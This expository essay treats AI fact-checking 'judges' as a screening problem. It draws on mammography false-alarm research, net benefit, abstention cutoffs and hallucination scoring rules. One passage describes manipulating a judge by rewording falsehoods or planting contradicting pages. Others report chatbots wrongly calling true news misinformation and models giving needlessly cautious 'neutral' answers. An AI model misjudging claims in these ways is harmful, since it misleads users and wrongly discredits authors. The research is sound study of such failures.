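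The harm from a false alarm is mostly psychological. For *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990) interviewed 126 Norwegian women who had had a false alarm and 152 whose mammograms were normal. Eighteen months later, 29% of the women who had had a false alarm were anxious about breast cancer, compared with 13% of the others. Seven women called the false alarm the worst thing they had ever experienced, but most remembered it as one of many minor stresses, and 98% said they would attend screening again.

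Studies disagree about how long the distress lasts. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* found that European studies reported long-term harm, lasting up to three years in Britain, while an American study found only a brief rise in anxiety. The review suggests that the questionnaires may explain the difference, since the European studies asked specifically about the effects of breast screening and the American one measured general anxiety. Heleno, Siersma and Brodersen (2015), in *Waiting time and the psychosocial consequences of false-positive mammography*, used a questionnaire specific to breast screening to follow 272 Danish women for three years after a false alarm. The effects faded over time. Women who had waited months for the all-clear did not do significantly worse than women who got it at the recall visit, so much of the harm seems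 to come from the alarm itself, even when doctors withdraw it quickly.

A false alarm can also lead to a missed cancer later by discouraging women from returning for screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes an American analysis of more than 3.5 million screenings, in which 77% of women came back after a correct all-clear. Only 61% came back after a false alarm that required a follow-up within months, and 56% after two false alarms in a row. Another study found that returns dropped by only about 3%, but the women who stayed away after a false alarm had more than three times the odds of an interval cancer. An AI judge's false debunkings could do similar damage if users learn from them to ignore its correct ones.

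### How many false alarms people accept

In *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results* (2000), Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues asked 479 women how many false alarms they would accept for each life saved. Sixty-three per cent would accept 500 or more, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more. The researchers estimated the actual number at between 30 and 200. The 76 women who had already had a false alarm with a biopsy were just as tolerant.

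These answers seem to justify a very cautious test, but they depend on what the women knew. Schwartz and colleagues considered whether the women had an exaggerated idea of the benefits and found little sign that they did. None thought that mammograms eliminated the risk of dying of breast cancer, although the most common guess was that they halved it, when the accepted figure at the time was a reduction of a third. The number of lives saved shouldn't have affected the answers much anyway, because the question was about false alarms per life saved. The women's beliefs about how bad a false alarm could be matter more, and 92% believed that a mammogram couldn't harm a woman without breast cancer.

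Hardly any of the women knew about overdiagnosis. Only 7% agreed that some breast cancers grow too slowly to affect a woman's health even without treatment. After the researchers described ductal carcinoma in situ, an early abnormality that often never becomes invasive, 60% of the women wanted to take it into account when deciding about screening. *The WISDOM Study*, a paper about an American screening trial, cites research in which women who learned about the risk of overdiagnosis became less positive about screening and less inclined to attend.

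Grayek, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Procedure for Eliciting Women's Preferences for Breast Cancer Screening Frequency*, gave 295 American women the numbers for all three outcomes. The figures below are one set, converted to numbers per 1,000 women. They cover ten years of screening from age 50 for women at average risk.

| Mammograms in ten years | Deaths from breast cancer | Women treated needlessly | Women with a false alarm |
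|---|---|---|---|
| No mammograms | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| One every 3 years | 7 | 4 | 280 |
| One every 2 years | 6 | 6 | 380 |
| One a year | 5 | 8 | 590 |

Moving from no screening to yearly screening prevents three deaths, gives 590 women at least one false alarm and leads to needless treatment for eight. The order in which the researchers presented the outcomes didn't affect the women's answers, but the women disagreed widely about how often they would want a mammogram. In an earlier survey that Grayek and colleagues cite, 4% to 5% of women would accept no unnecessary treatment, however many deaths screening prevented.

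A developer who asks users how many false debunkings they would accept should expect the same difficulty. People who think a wrong "false" label is a minor nuisance will accept many, and may change their minds when they hear what happened to an author whose genuine work was labeled false.

### Net benefit

Once somebody has chosen how many false alarms a correct one is worth, a measure called net benefit can compare tests. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin brought it into wide use in medicine in 2006, and *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the formula back to Peirce, the 19th-century American philosopher. For n people,

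net benefit = (correct alarms − w × false alarms) / n

where t is the treatment threshold from the previous section, and w is its odds, t / (1 − t). *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. The odds are 20 to 80, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and each unnecessary biopsy cancels a quarter of a correct one.

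Suppose 1,000 women have a mammogram and 12 of them have cancer. Test A performs like the English programme. Test B is an invented version that finds one more cancer and raises 72 more false alarms. The last three columns show net benefit per 1,000 women at different thresholds.

| | Cancers found | False alarms | Threshold 1% | Threshold 2% | Threshold 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 9 | 28 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
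| Test B | 10 | 100 | 9.0 | 8.0 | −1.1 |
| Recall everyone | 12 | 988 | 2.0 | −8.2 | −97.8 |
| Recall nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of 8.4 means the test is as good as one that finds 8.4 cancers without any false alarms. Test B is better if finding one cancer justifies more than 72 false alarms, which corresponds to a threshold below about 1.4%. At a threshold of 10%, Test B is worse than not screening.

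We can use the survey answers to choose between these tests. If detecting about 11 cancers saves one life, a woman who would accept 500 false alarms per life saved would accept about 45 per cancer found. Test B gives 72 more false alarms than Test A and finds one more cancer, so she should prefer Test A. A woman who would accept 10,000 false alarms per life saved should prefer Test B. But this assumes that the extra cancer is as dangerous as the average one. If it is overdiagnosed, Test B adds 72 false alarms and one unnecessary treatment, with no benefit.

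The same calculation works for an AI judge. In the mostly true stream, telling the imaginary judge to be more sceptical raised its correct debunkings from 90 to 98 and its false ones from 90 to about 275. If a false endorsement is four times as bad as a false debunking, the instruction lowered net benefit from 67.5 to about 29 per 1,000 claims. Unlike the catch rate, net benefit depends on the number of mistakes of each kind, so it accounts for the base rate.

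### AI in the Swedish screening programme

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, tested whether AI could help radiologists read mammograms. Its final results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (2026), by Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson. The trial assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. Lund University explains that in the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

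| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from an earlier analysis of the trial. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that AI support raised detection by 29% and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found recall rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. Both papers report a false alarm rate of about 1.5% with and without AI.

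Finding more cancers with no more false alarms means better discernment, because a greater readiness to suspect cancer would by itself have raised false alarms too. Discernment, which signal detection theory measures as d′, rose from about 2.8 to 3.0.

The evidence that AI support prevents missed cancers is weaker. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was planned to test only whether AI support was no more than 20% worse on this measure. AI support met that standard, but the trial did not establish that it was better.

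Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The rest of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier, or might never have caused harm. The share of cancers caught doesn't show which explanation is right, because it is the number found by screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Finding more harmless cancers would raise this share even if interval cancers stayed the same.

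The position paper argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues found that the higher catch rate came from invasive cancers, not in situ ones, which also counts against overdiagnosis as the main explanation. But some invasive cancers grow slowly too. Counting deaths, or comparing the total number of cancers in the two groups over many years, would be a more direct test.

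### From mammograms to claims

The most useful idea for an AI judge is to follow a quick test with a more accurate one. A mammogram takes minutes, and only women with a suspicious result go on to ultrasound scans or biopsies. Suppose an AI judge runs a quick check on 1,000 claims and flags 37, of which 9 are false and 28 true, as in the English figures. A slower check that is right 95% of the time, whether a claim is true or false, would still flag eight or nine of the false claims but only one or two of the true ones. The share of flagged claims that are false would rise from 24% to about 86%.

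The slow check could not achieve this alone. If it examined all 1,000 claims, it would catch about 11 of the 12 false ones but wrongly flag about 49 true ones, for a flag precision of 19%. It works well as the second check because the quick check has already narrowed the claims to 37 and raised the share of false ones from about 1% to 24%.

This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A biopsy examines tissue, which an X-ray can't do, but a language model that answers the same question twice may repeat its error. The second check should therefore use new evidence, such as the original document or an expert's judgment. For example, when a citation checker flags a reference, someone can look it up. The second check can't catch errors that the quick check has passed, so the quick check should flag doubtful claims rather than pass them.

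The wording of a first screening result matters too. The NHS tells women that they need further tests, and its leaflet says that most people who need them don't have cancer. An AI judge that called a claim false after a quick check would be like a screening service that sent out a cancer diagnosis after a single X-ray.

Corrections that are accurate but useless resemble overdiagnosis. Suppose a fact-checking model labels a news report about a bridge collapse "false" because the bridge was 298 metres long and not 300. The label may lead readers to doubt that the bridge collapsed. If a developer rewards the model for every error it catches, it will make more of these corrections, and its catch rate will improve just as a screening programme's does when it finds harmless cancers. One remedy is to count a flag as correct only if the error would have changed what a reader believed or did about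 something that matters.

Some features of screening don't carry over to an AI judge. A recall letter is private and implies no wrongdoing, whereas a "false" label on a public post can damage the author's reputation before anyone runs a second check. Patients can also decline screening, but people usually can't opt out of having an AI judge their posts.

Many claims have no equivalent of a biopsy. If two people disagree about what one of them said in a private meeting, there may be no better test to follow a suspicious first result. Missed falsehoods are also harder to find than missed cancers. An interval cancer usually causes symptoms that lead the woman to see a doctor, and the NHS then reviews her earlier mammograms. If a judge endorses a false claim, nobody may ever notice.

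People can also study an AI judge to find its weaknesses, which tumours can't do to a radiologist. Someone can reword a falsehood until the judge accepts it, or try to get a true report labelled false. A company facing an accurate safety complaint could publish pages contradicting it for the AI to find, or spread a version with one invented detail so that the whole story is labelled false. Error rates measured on ordinary claims, unlike those measured on ordinary mammograms, can therefore get much worse as soon as somebody has a reason to make the judge fail.

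## When to withhold a verdict

A judge that may answer only "true" or "false" will sometimes give a verdict it has little reason to believe. Letting it answer "unsure" can prevent some of those mistakes. But "unsure" also does harm, because the person who asked still doesn't know what to do, so the developer has to set a penalty for it as well as for the two errors.

### Two cutoffs instead of one

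Let U be the cost of withholding a verdict. As before, p is the probability that the claim is true, D the cost of a false debunking and E the cost of a false endorsement. Affirming costs (1 − p)E on average, denying costs pD, and withholding costs U whether or not the claim is true. Affirming is at least as cheap as withholding when

(1 − p)E ≤ U, which means p ≥ 1 − U/E

Denying is at least as cheap as withholding when

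pD ≤ U, which means p ≤ U/D

Between these two cutoffs, the judge should withhold its verdict.

Suppose the penalty is 10 for denying a true claim (D), 5 for affirming a false one (E) and 1 for answering "unsure" (U). The judge should deny claims that are at most 10% likely to be true, affirm claims that are at least 80% likely, and answer "unsure" to the rest. It needs to be more certain to deny a claim than to affirm one (90% versus 80%) because a wrong denial carries twice the penalty. If the judge couldn't answer "unsure", it should affirm any claim more than 5/15, or 33%, likely to be true. It would then affirm a claim that is 40% likely, for an average penalty of 3, when the penalty for withholding a verdict would be 1.

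The table applies both rules to the imaginary judge from the first section, in the stream of 900 true claims and 100 false ones.

| Per 1,000 claims | "True" or "false" only | With "unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| False debunkings | 7 | 1 |
| False endorsements | 44 | 17 |
| Withheld verdicts | 0 | 98 |
| Total cost | 291 | 194 |

Withholding a verdict on about a tenth of the claims cuts the total loss by a third. About half of the withheld claims are false, compared with a tenth of all claims, so they are a good place for a human checker to start.

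Withholding is never worthwhile if U is too high. As U rises, the two cutoffs move towards each other, and they meet when

U = DE / (D + E)

In the example, this limit is 50/15, or about 3.3. If the two errors are equally bad, the limit is half the harm of one error. Withholding a verdict can easily do more harm than that when someone has to act at once. A family that asks whether an evacuation order is genuine may stay at home if the answer is "unsure". If the order is real, that is as bad as being told it is fake.

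*Answer or Abstain* (2026) traces this "reject option" to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. Chow was working on machines that recognise written characters and could pass a doubtful one to a person instead of guessing. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two classes when both kinds of error are equally bad. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the machine should decide only when the probability of a given class is below c or above 1 − c. These are the cutoffs above with D and E equal to 1 and U equal to c.

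*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody has the exact probabilities that Chow's rule needs, and describes methods that choose two points on the ROC curve instead. One method limits the share of cases left undecided, then finds the pair of cutoffs with the lowest cost. That could suit a developer whose human checkers have time for only 50 claims a day.

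### Contradicted or just not mentioned

A judge can be unsure because the evidence is mixed or because it found none. If it found none, it can easily mistake that lack of evidence for a sign that the claim is false.

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had AI models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, and used another model to check claims from the articles against Wikipedia and a list of trusted websites. The checker could answer "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient", and its instructions allowed "refuted" only when a source stated something incompatible with the claim. For example, if an article says that a school opened in 1920 and the source says 1850, the claim is refuted. If the source says only that the school is in Paris and offers art classes, the evidence is insufficient.

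The checker also had to explain each verdict. When it answered "refuted" but its explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention", the researchers' software changed the verdict to "insufficient". This happened to 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts.

On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the checker found 68.4% of GPT-5 mini's claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% unverifiable. If it had counted the unverifiable claims as refuted, almost 32% would have appeared false. "Refuted" was still the least reliable verdict. A human expert who reviewed a sample checked against Wikipedia agreed with 94% of the "insufficient" verdicts but only 82% of the "refuted" ones.

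The instructions also included the rule that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. That was sensible for this system, which looked at one Wikipedia article or at most three web pages for each subject, but it isn't always true. Finding nothing counts against a claim if a search would probably have found evidence were the claim true. Suppose the judge starts with a 50% probability that a prime minister resigned yesterday. A news search would have perhaps a 1% chance of finding nothing if the claim were true, and would find nothing if it were false. Finding nothing therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.01, which lowers the probability to about 1%. For a claim about the founding date of a village school, a search would probably find nothing either way, so the probability stays at 50%. With the cutoffs in the example, the judge should deny the resignation and withhold its verdict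 on the school.

Models also make the opposite mistake of judging a claim supported when the source doesn't address it. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about their contents. The models had to classify each claim as supported, refuted or not addressed by the decision. They wrongly classified 4.3% of the refuted claims as supported, and 15.4% of the claims that the decision didn't address. The gap was widest for Llama 3.3 70B, at 4% and 49%. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with less than 4% for both, although it had helped to build the test.

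The models did worst on false claims that the court had discussed an earlier case. They classified 72% of these correctly, compared with 97% of the claims that misstated the conditions of a ruling. A model can catch a misstated condition by finding the sentence that contradicts it, but it has to read the whole decision to establish that a case is never mentioned.

Some of the hardest claims were true but not in the document. One described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", while the decision cited only the number of the traffic law section that covers this offense. Demir and Canbaz count "supported" as an error here because lawyers need to know what a decision contains. "Supported" would be the better answer for somebody who only wants to know whether the claim is true. A developer therefore has to decide whether the judge should check claims against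 a document or against all the information available to it, and tell users which.

### How models use the third option

Models given the same evidence and instructions can differ greatly in how often they withhold. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Kumar, 2026) tested three small open models on 2,035 scientific claims, each with the five most relevant sentences from a source. The models could answer "support", "contradict" or "not enough evidence".

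| | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims recognised (of 858) | 63% | 74% | 82% |
| Contradicted claims recognised (of 152) | 80% | 39% | 27% |
| Contradicted claims called "supported" | 2 | 32 | 57 |
| Claims without enough evidence called "supported" (of 1,025) | 35 | 65 | 179 |

Qwen3 answered "not enough evidence" for 289 of the supported claims, or 33.7%. Mistral correctly labelled more of the supported claims, but it also labelled more than a third of the contradicted ones as supported. Some of Qwen3's "not enough evidence" answers may have been justified, because the five sentences didn't always include the key ones. But in a separate set of claims used for tuning, they included at least one key sentence 94% of the time, so missing evidence probably explains only a small share of those answers.

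Which model is better depends on how bad each error is. Qwen3 withheld a verdict on 83 more supported claims than Llama did, and endorsed 30 fewer contradicted ones. On those two counts alone, Qwen3 is the better choice if a false endorsement is more than about 2.8 times as bad as a withheld verdict. In the earlier example, it is five times as bad.

Narayanan and colleagues also tried withholding a verdict whenever the language model disagreed with an older, more specialised model. This lowered accuracy for all three language models. With Qwen3, the rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts but replaced 133 right ones with "not enough evidence". The older model was right about only 37% of the claims, so its disagreement was a poor reason for doubt. However, when verdicts are scored by accuracy, a needless "not enough evidence" is as bad as a wrong verdict. With Mistral, the rule corrected 77 wrong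 verdicts and replaced 178 right ones, so it would have been worthwhile if a wrong verdict did at least 2.3 times as much harm as needlessly withholding one.

Withholding a verdict too often can look like good behaviour. *Bridging the computational-experimental gap* used a language model to look for promising Alzheimer's drugs and compared its reading of 50 abstracts with that of human experts. They disagreed about nine, and each time the model answered "neutral" where the experts saw weak or indirect support. The researchers regarded these errors as safely conservative. The neutral answers did avoid false leads, but each one could also lead researchers to overlook a potential treatment.

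### Scoring that rewards honest uncertainty

Most tests of AI models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a model that doesn't know somebody's birthday. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so the model scores better on average by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know. Developers who choose models by these scores therefore favour the ones that guess.

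The research paper of the same name, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, proposes giving the model a confidence target t as part of the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence p is greater than the target t, so the model should answer only then. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% gives 3, and 90% gives 9. Some exams have used similar penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT.

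A judge of truth needs two penalties because one of its errors is worse than the other. With penalties of 10 for wrongly doubting (D), 5 for wrongly affirming (E) and 1 for answering "unsure" (U), the judge needs to be 80% confident to answer "true" and 90% confident to answer "false". A right verdict should therefore earn 1 point and "unsure" 0, while a wrong "true" should lose 4 points and a wrong "false" 9. Each score is 1 minus the original penalty, so the two scoring methods are equivalent.

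*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested stated scoring rules on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. The models declined more questions as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them.

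The researchers also tried having the model answer twice and decline if its answers were inconsistent. When the question didn't state the scoring rule, this remedy reduced Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected it. When the question did state the rule, the remedy improved the scores of all four models at every penalty.

Others have begun to use the idea. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a target of 50%. Researchers have also built penalties into training. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), earlier methods trained a model for one fixed penalty, or a separate model for each, while the paper's method trains a single model to follow whatever target it is given.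 *CalibraRL* (2026) discourages unnecessary "I don't know" answers as well as wrong ones, because a model penalized only for mistakes can learn never to answer.

A model that declines to answer more often isn't necessarily following the target. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. With a stated target of 75%, they declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% made almost no difference, so the models were responding to the mention of abstaining rather than to the number. The target had little effect even when Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was right.

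Moon also applied the target outside the model, by estimating the probability that each answer was right and having software use that estimate to decide whether to give the answer. This guarantees that a higher target never produces more answers. But when Moon calibrated the probabilities on one set of questions and used them on another, the method did worse at a target of 75% than offering "I abstain" as an option. Developers who set cutoffs in software should therefore calibrate them on the kinds of claims their judge will receive.

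### Objections to "unsure"

A company may use "unsure" to avoid blame. A wrong verdict can end up in the news, but few people complain about a withheld one, so the company may set the penalty for withholding far below the harm it does to users. Suppose the developers of the imaginary judge set this penalty, U, at 0.1 when the real harm is 1. The cutoffs move to 1% and 98%, and the judge withholds on 330 of the 1,000 claims and catches only nine of the 100 false ones. The total harm is about 343, compared with 291 if the judge had no "unsure" option at all. One safeguard is to publish how often the judge withholds and regularly check a sample of those cases to see whether there was enough evidence for a verdict.

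Readers may also treat "unsure" as a verdict. In DeVerna's experiment, people were more likely to believe false headlines when ChatGPT was unsure about them. If some readers act as though "unsure" means "true" and the rest as though it means "false", the average harm from withholding lies between the harm from affirming and the harm from denying, so withholding is never better than the less harmful verdict. "Unsure" is useful only if it leads people to do something different, such as waiting, checking elsewhere or taking an easy precaution.

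Looking for more evidence may be better than either giving a verdict or answering "unsure". Suppose a claim has a probability of 50%, withholding a verdict carries a loss of 1, and one more search would give the right answer 90% of the time. After the search, the probability would be either 90% or 10%, with equal chance. Affirming at 90% carries an expected loss of 0.5 and denying at 10% carries an expected loss of 1, so the average is 0.75. The search therefore saves 0.25 and is worth doing only if the search itself adds a smaller loss than that. A search that was right 99% of the time would save more than 0.9. One decisive source, such as an official register, can therefore be worth more than several weak ones.

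More checking can also make a true claim less likely to be accepted. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a procedure in which a person tests an AI's claim with a series of small checks and accepts it only after enough of them succeed. Each check makes it harder for a false claim to be accepted, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail by mistake. If a true claim passes each check 95% of the time, and the checks are independent, it has a 77% chance of passing all five of five checks and a 60% chance of passing all ten of ten. The procedure rejects any claim that is still undecided when time runs out. That makes sense for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, but a judge of truth should then say "unsure", because running out of time is not evidence that a claim is false.

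### How to word a withheld verdict

If the judge answers only "unverified", readers can't tell whether it found conflicting evidence, found nothing or didn't look. In a better answer, the judge states what it checked, what it found and what would settle the claim.

| Reason for withholding | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| No evidence either way | "I checked the school's website and two local newspapers, and none of them gives a founding date. The county archive may have it." |
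| Sources disagree | "The police say 12 people were hurt and the hospital says 19. I can't tell whether they counted the same people. The final accident report should explain the difference." |
| Some evidence, but not enough | "Two customers describe the same fault, so it may be real, but I found no test results. The manufacturer or the safety regulator could confirm it." |
| The claim is unclear | "Violent crime fell last year, but reported fraud rose. Which did you mean by 'crime'?" |

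If waiting could be dangerous, the answer should also include a precaution. For the report of contaminated infant formula, the judge could say that it has found no recall notice and suggest using another batch until the manufacturer replies. That gives the parent most of the benefit of a correct warning without telling everyone else that the formula is contaminated.

The wording should not hint at a verdict the judge hasn't reached. "There is no evidence for this claim" sounds like a denial, and it overstates the case if the judge looked at only three pages. "I found nothing about this in the three pages I checked" is more accurate. If the story is still developing, the answer should also give the date of the search, since AI judges withhold more often on recent events and a later search may find what the first one missed.

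## Which way AI judges err

A threshold gives good verdicts only if the model's probabilities are accurate, and these can be too low for one kind of claim and too high for another. In recent tests, AI judges denied surprising news that broke after their training and accepted faked pictures and foreign propaganda. A developer who knows which way a judge errs on each kind of claim can adjust its thresholds to compensate.

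### Denying the news

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Brian Barrett, executive editor of WIRED, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity answered that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot got the story right.

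WIRED called the mistakes expected behaviour, because a language model knows nothing about events after its training data ends, which for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). When they asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that the problem was how the system decides when to search. Searching is slow and expensive, so chatbots don't do it for every question. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and may have used less computing power on it.

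Marcus got a correct answer from ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading about the test, and suspected that OpenAI had already patched this specific problem. If so, the Tow Center's retest is weaker evidence about how ChatGPT normally decides when to search. But accurate reports were online when Barrett asked his question, and two other chatbots answered it correctly, so old training data can't be the whole explanation.

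The two chatbots that failed also took their lack of any record of the January 2026 raid as evidence against it. A model trained in 2024 would have no such record whether or not the raid happened, so the lack of one was no reason for doubt. Without a search, the honest answer was that the model's information ended in 2024 and it hadn't looked for anything newer.

These denials also did more harm than a plain "false" would have, because they implied that someone had fooled the user. The Tow Center's researchers worry that such answers could convince people that accurate news reports had manipulated them.

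In a milder form of the same fault, some chatbots give outdated rules or figures as if they were current. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported this in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, after asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None of the chatbots repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive topics such as asylum support. Citation checkers can make a similar mistake when they flag genuine papers that are too recent to be in the model's training data.

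### Truths without a source

*Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) studied how a language model could keep learning from its users without learning their lies. An AI judge ruled each claim true or false before the model could learn it. Some claims were about invented people, so the judge couldn't know the answer from its training. Others changed a real fact. The researchers treated some of these changes as lies and others as legitimate updates, as though the world had changed. For half of the true claims, the judge also saw a sentence from a trusted source.

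| Claims the judge accepted | Phi-4 (14B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Lies about known facts | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lies about invented people | 0.5% | 0% |
| New truths with a source | 99% | 65% |
| New truths without a source | 0% | 0% |
| Updates with a source | 30% | 40% |
| Updates without a source | 4% | 1% |

Both judges rarely accepted lies but rejected every new truth that came without a source. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, did much the same in a separate run, approving about 2 of 170 lies and rejecting about 198 of 390 true claims. Nearly all the true claims it rejected were unsourced.

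Rejecting these claims makes sense when deciding what a model should permanently learn, since it can learn a missed truth later. But "false" is the wrong verdict to give a reader. The judges had no evidence either way and should have answered "unsure", but they weren't given that option. If a developer turns such a judge into a public fact-checker without adding it, the fact-checker will wrongly debunk every witness who is the first to report something.

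The low scores on updates are harder to interpret. The updates were true only within the experiment, so a judge that rejected one was right about the real world. But its instructions said that any source it saw was correct, and AI judges in actual use face the same conflict whenever a fact they learned in training changes.

Metales and Grabenheinrich also measured how strongly each claim conflicted with what the learning model already knew, by comparing the probability it gave the claim with the probability it gave its own answer. A filter based on this measure held back 77% of the lies about known facts, but also 75% of the legitimate updates. A randomly chosen lie conflicted more than a randomly chosen update only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A judge that doubts whatever contradicts its memory will therefore doubt legitimate updates about as often as lies.

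### A proof the model has never heard of

A judge needs some way to accept a claim that seems almost impossible. Suppose somebody tells a model trained before November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP has been proved. This conjecture is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in computer science, and had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. Computers can quickly calculate a similar number, the determinant. VP ≠ VNP means that they can't do the same for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications required grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

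The claim is true. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November, both with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

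The model has none of this information, but it can use the fact that people often announce proofs of famous conjectures and that most of those proofs contain mistakes. Suppose its prior probability that such a proof is right is 1 in 1,000, so the odds against this one are 999 to 1. If a false endorsement is four times as bad as a false debunking, the threshold for endorsing the proof is 80%, and reaching it takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 × 999, or about 4,000. The starting odds and the figures below are invented.

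| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the proof is right | Chance if it is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has no memory of a proof | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Experts write that the proof is right | 90% | 1 in 500 | 450 | 31% |
| The proof passes a proof checker | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 90,000 | 99% |

The checker's result is such strong evidence because the program tests every step, and a wrong proof nearly always has a step that fails. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't quite mean VP ≠ VNP, or that the file assumes something it should have proved. Someone has to check for this by reading the statement and the list of assumptions, which is far less work than reading the proof. Even if one wrong proof in 10,000 got past both the program and the reader, the likelihood ratio would be 9,000 and the probability about 90%,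 still above the threshold.

The judge gets this evidence only if it runs the checker or finds a reliable report from somebody who has. A website's claim that a checked version exists is much weaker evidence, since anyone can write one. The experts may have trusted the proof because it passed the checker, so the judge can't simply multiply the last two likelihood ratios together.

The starting odds can also be out of date. A figure of 1 in 1,000 might suit a period when most announcements came from amateurs. If half of the announcements by leading AI laboratories are now right, the odds that a given one is right start at 1 to 1, and a likelihood ratio of 4 is enough. A model that learned the old base rate will doubt these announcements far too much, even if it reasons well from that starting point.

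### When "verify" backfires

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested whether telling AI models to verify what they read protects them against falsehoods, using six models and 3,629 questions about dated events. For each question, an AI model wrote three passages: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a planted wrong answer, and one that didn't settle the matter. The baseline prompt told the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed if the two conflicted. The "verify" prompt told them to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from it or decline.

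The table shows some of the results. "Older" events happened before the model's training data ended, and "newer" ones afterwards.

| | Gave the planted answer: baseline → verify | Right with a true passage: baseline → verify |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, older events | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.3% → 62.5% |
| o4-mini, older events | 33.9% → 87.0% | 85.8% → 64.2% |
| o4-mini, newer events | 80.5% → 94.2% | 86.2% → 83.7% |
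| Llama 4 Maverick, newer events | 88.8% → 76.9% | 82.0% → 62.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, newer events | 71.6% → 60.9% | 71.6% → 56.0% |

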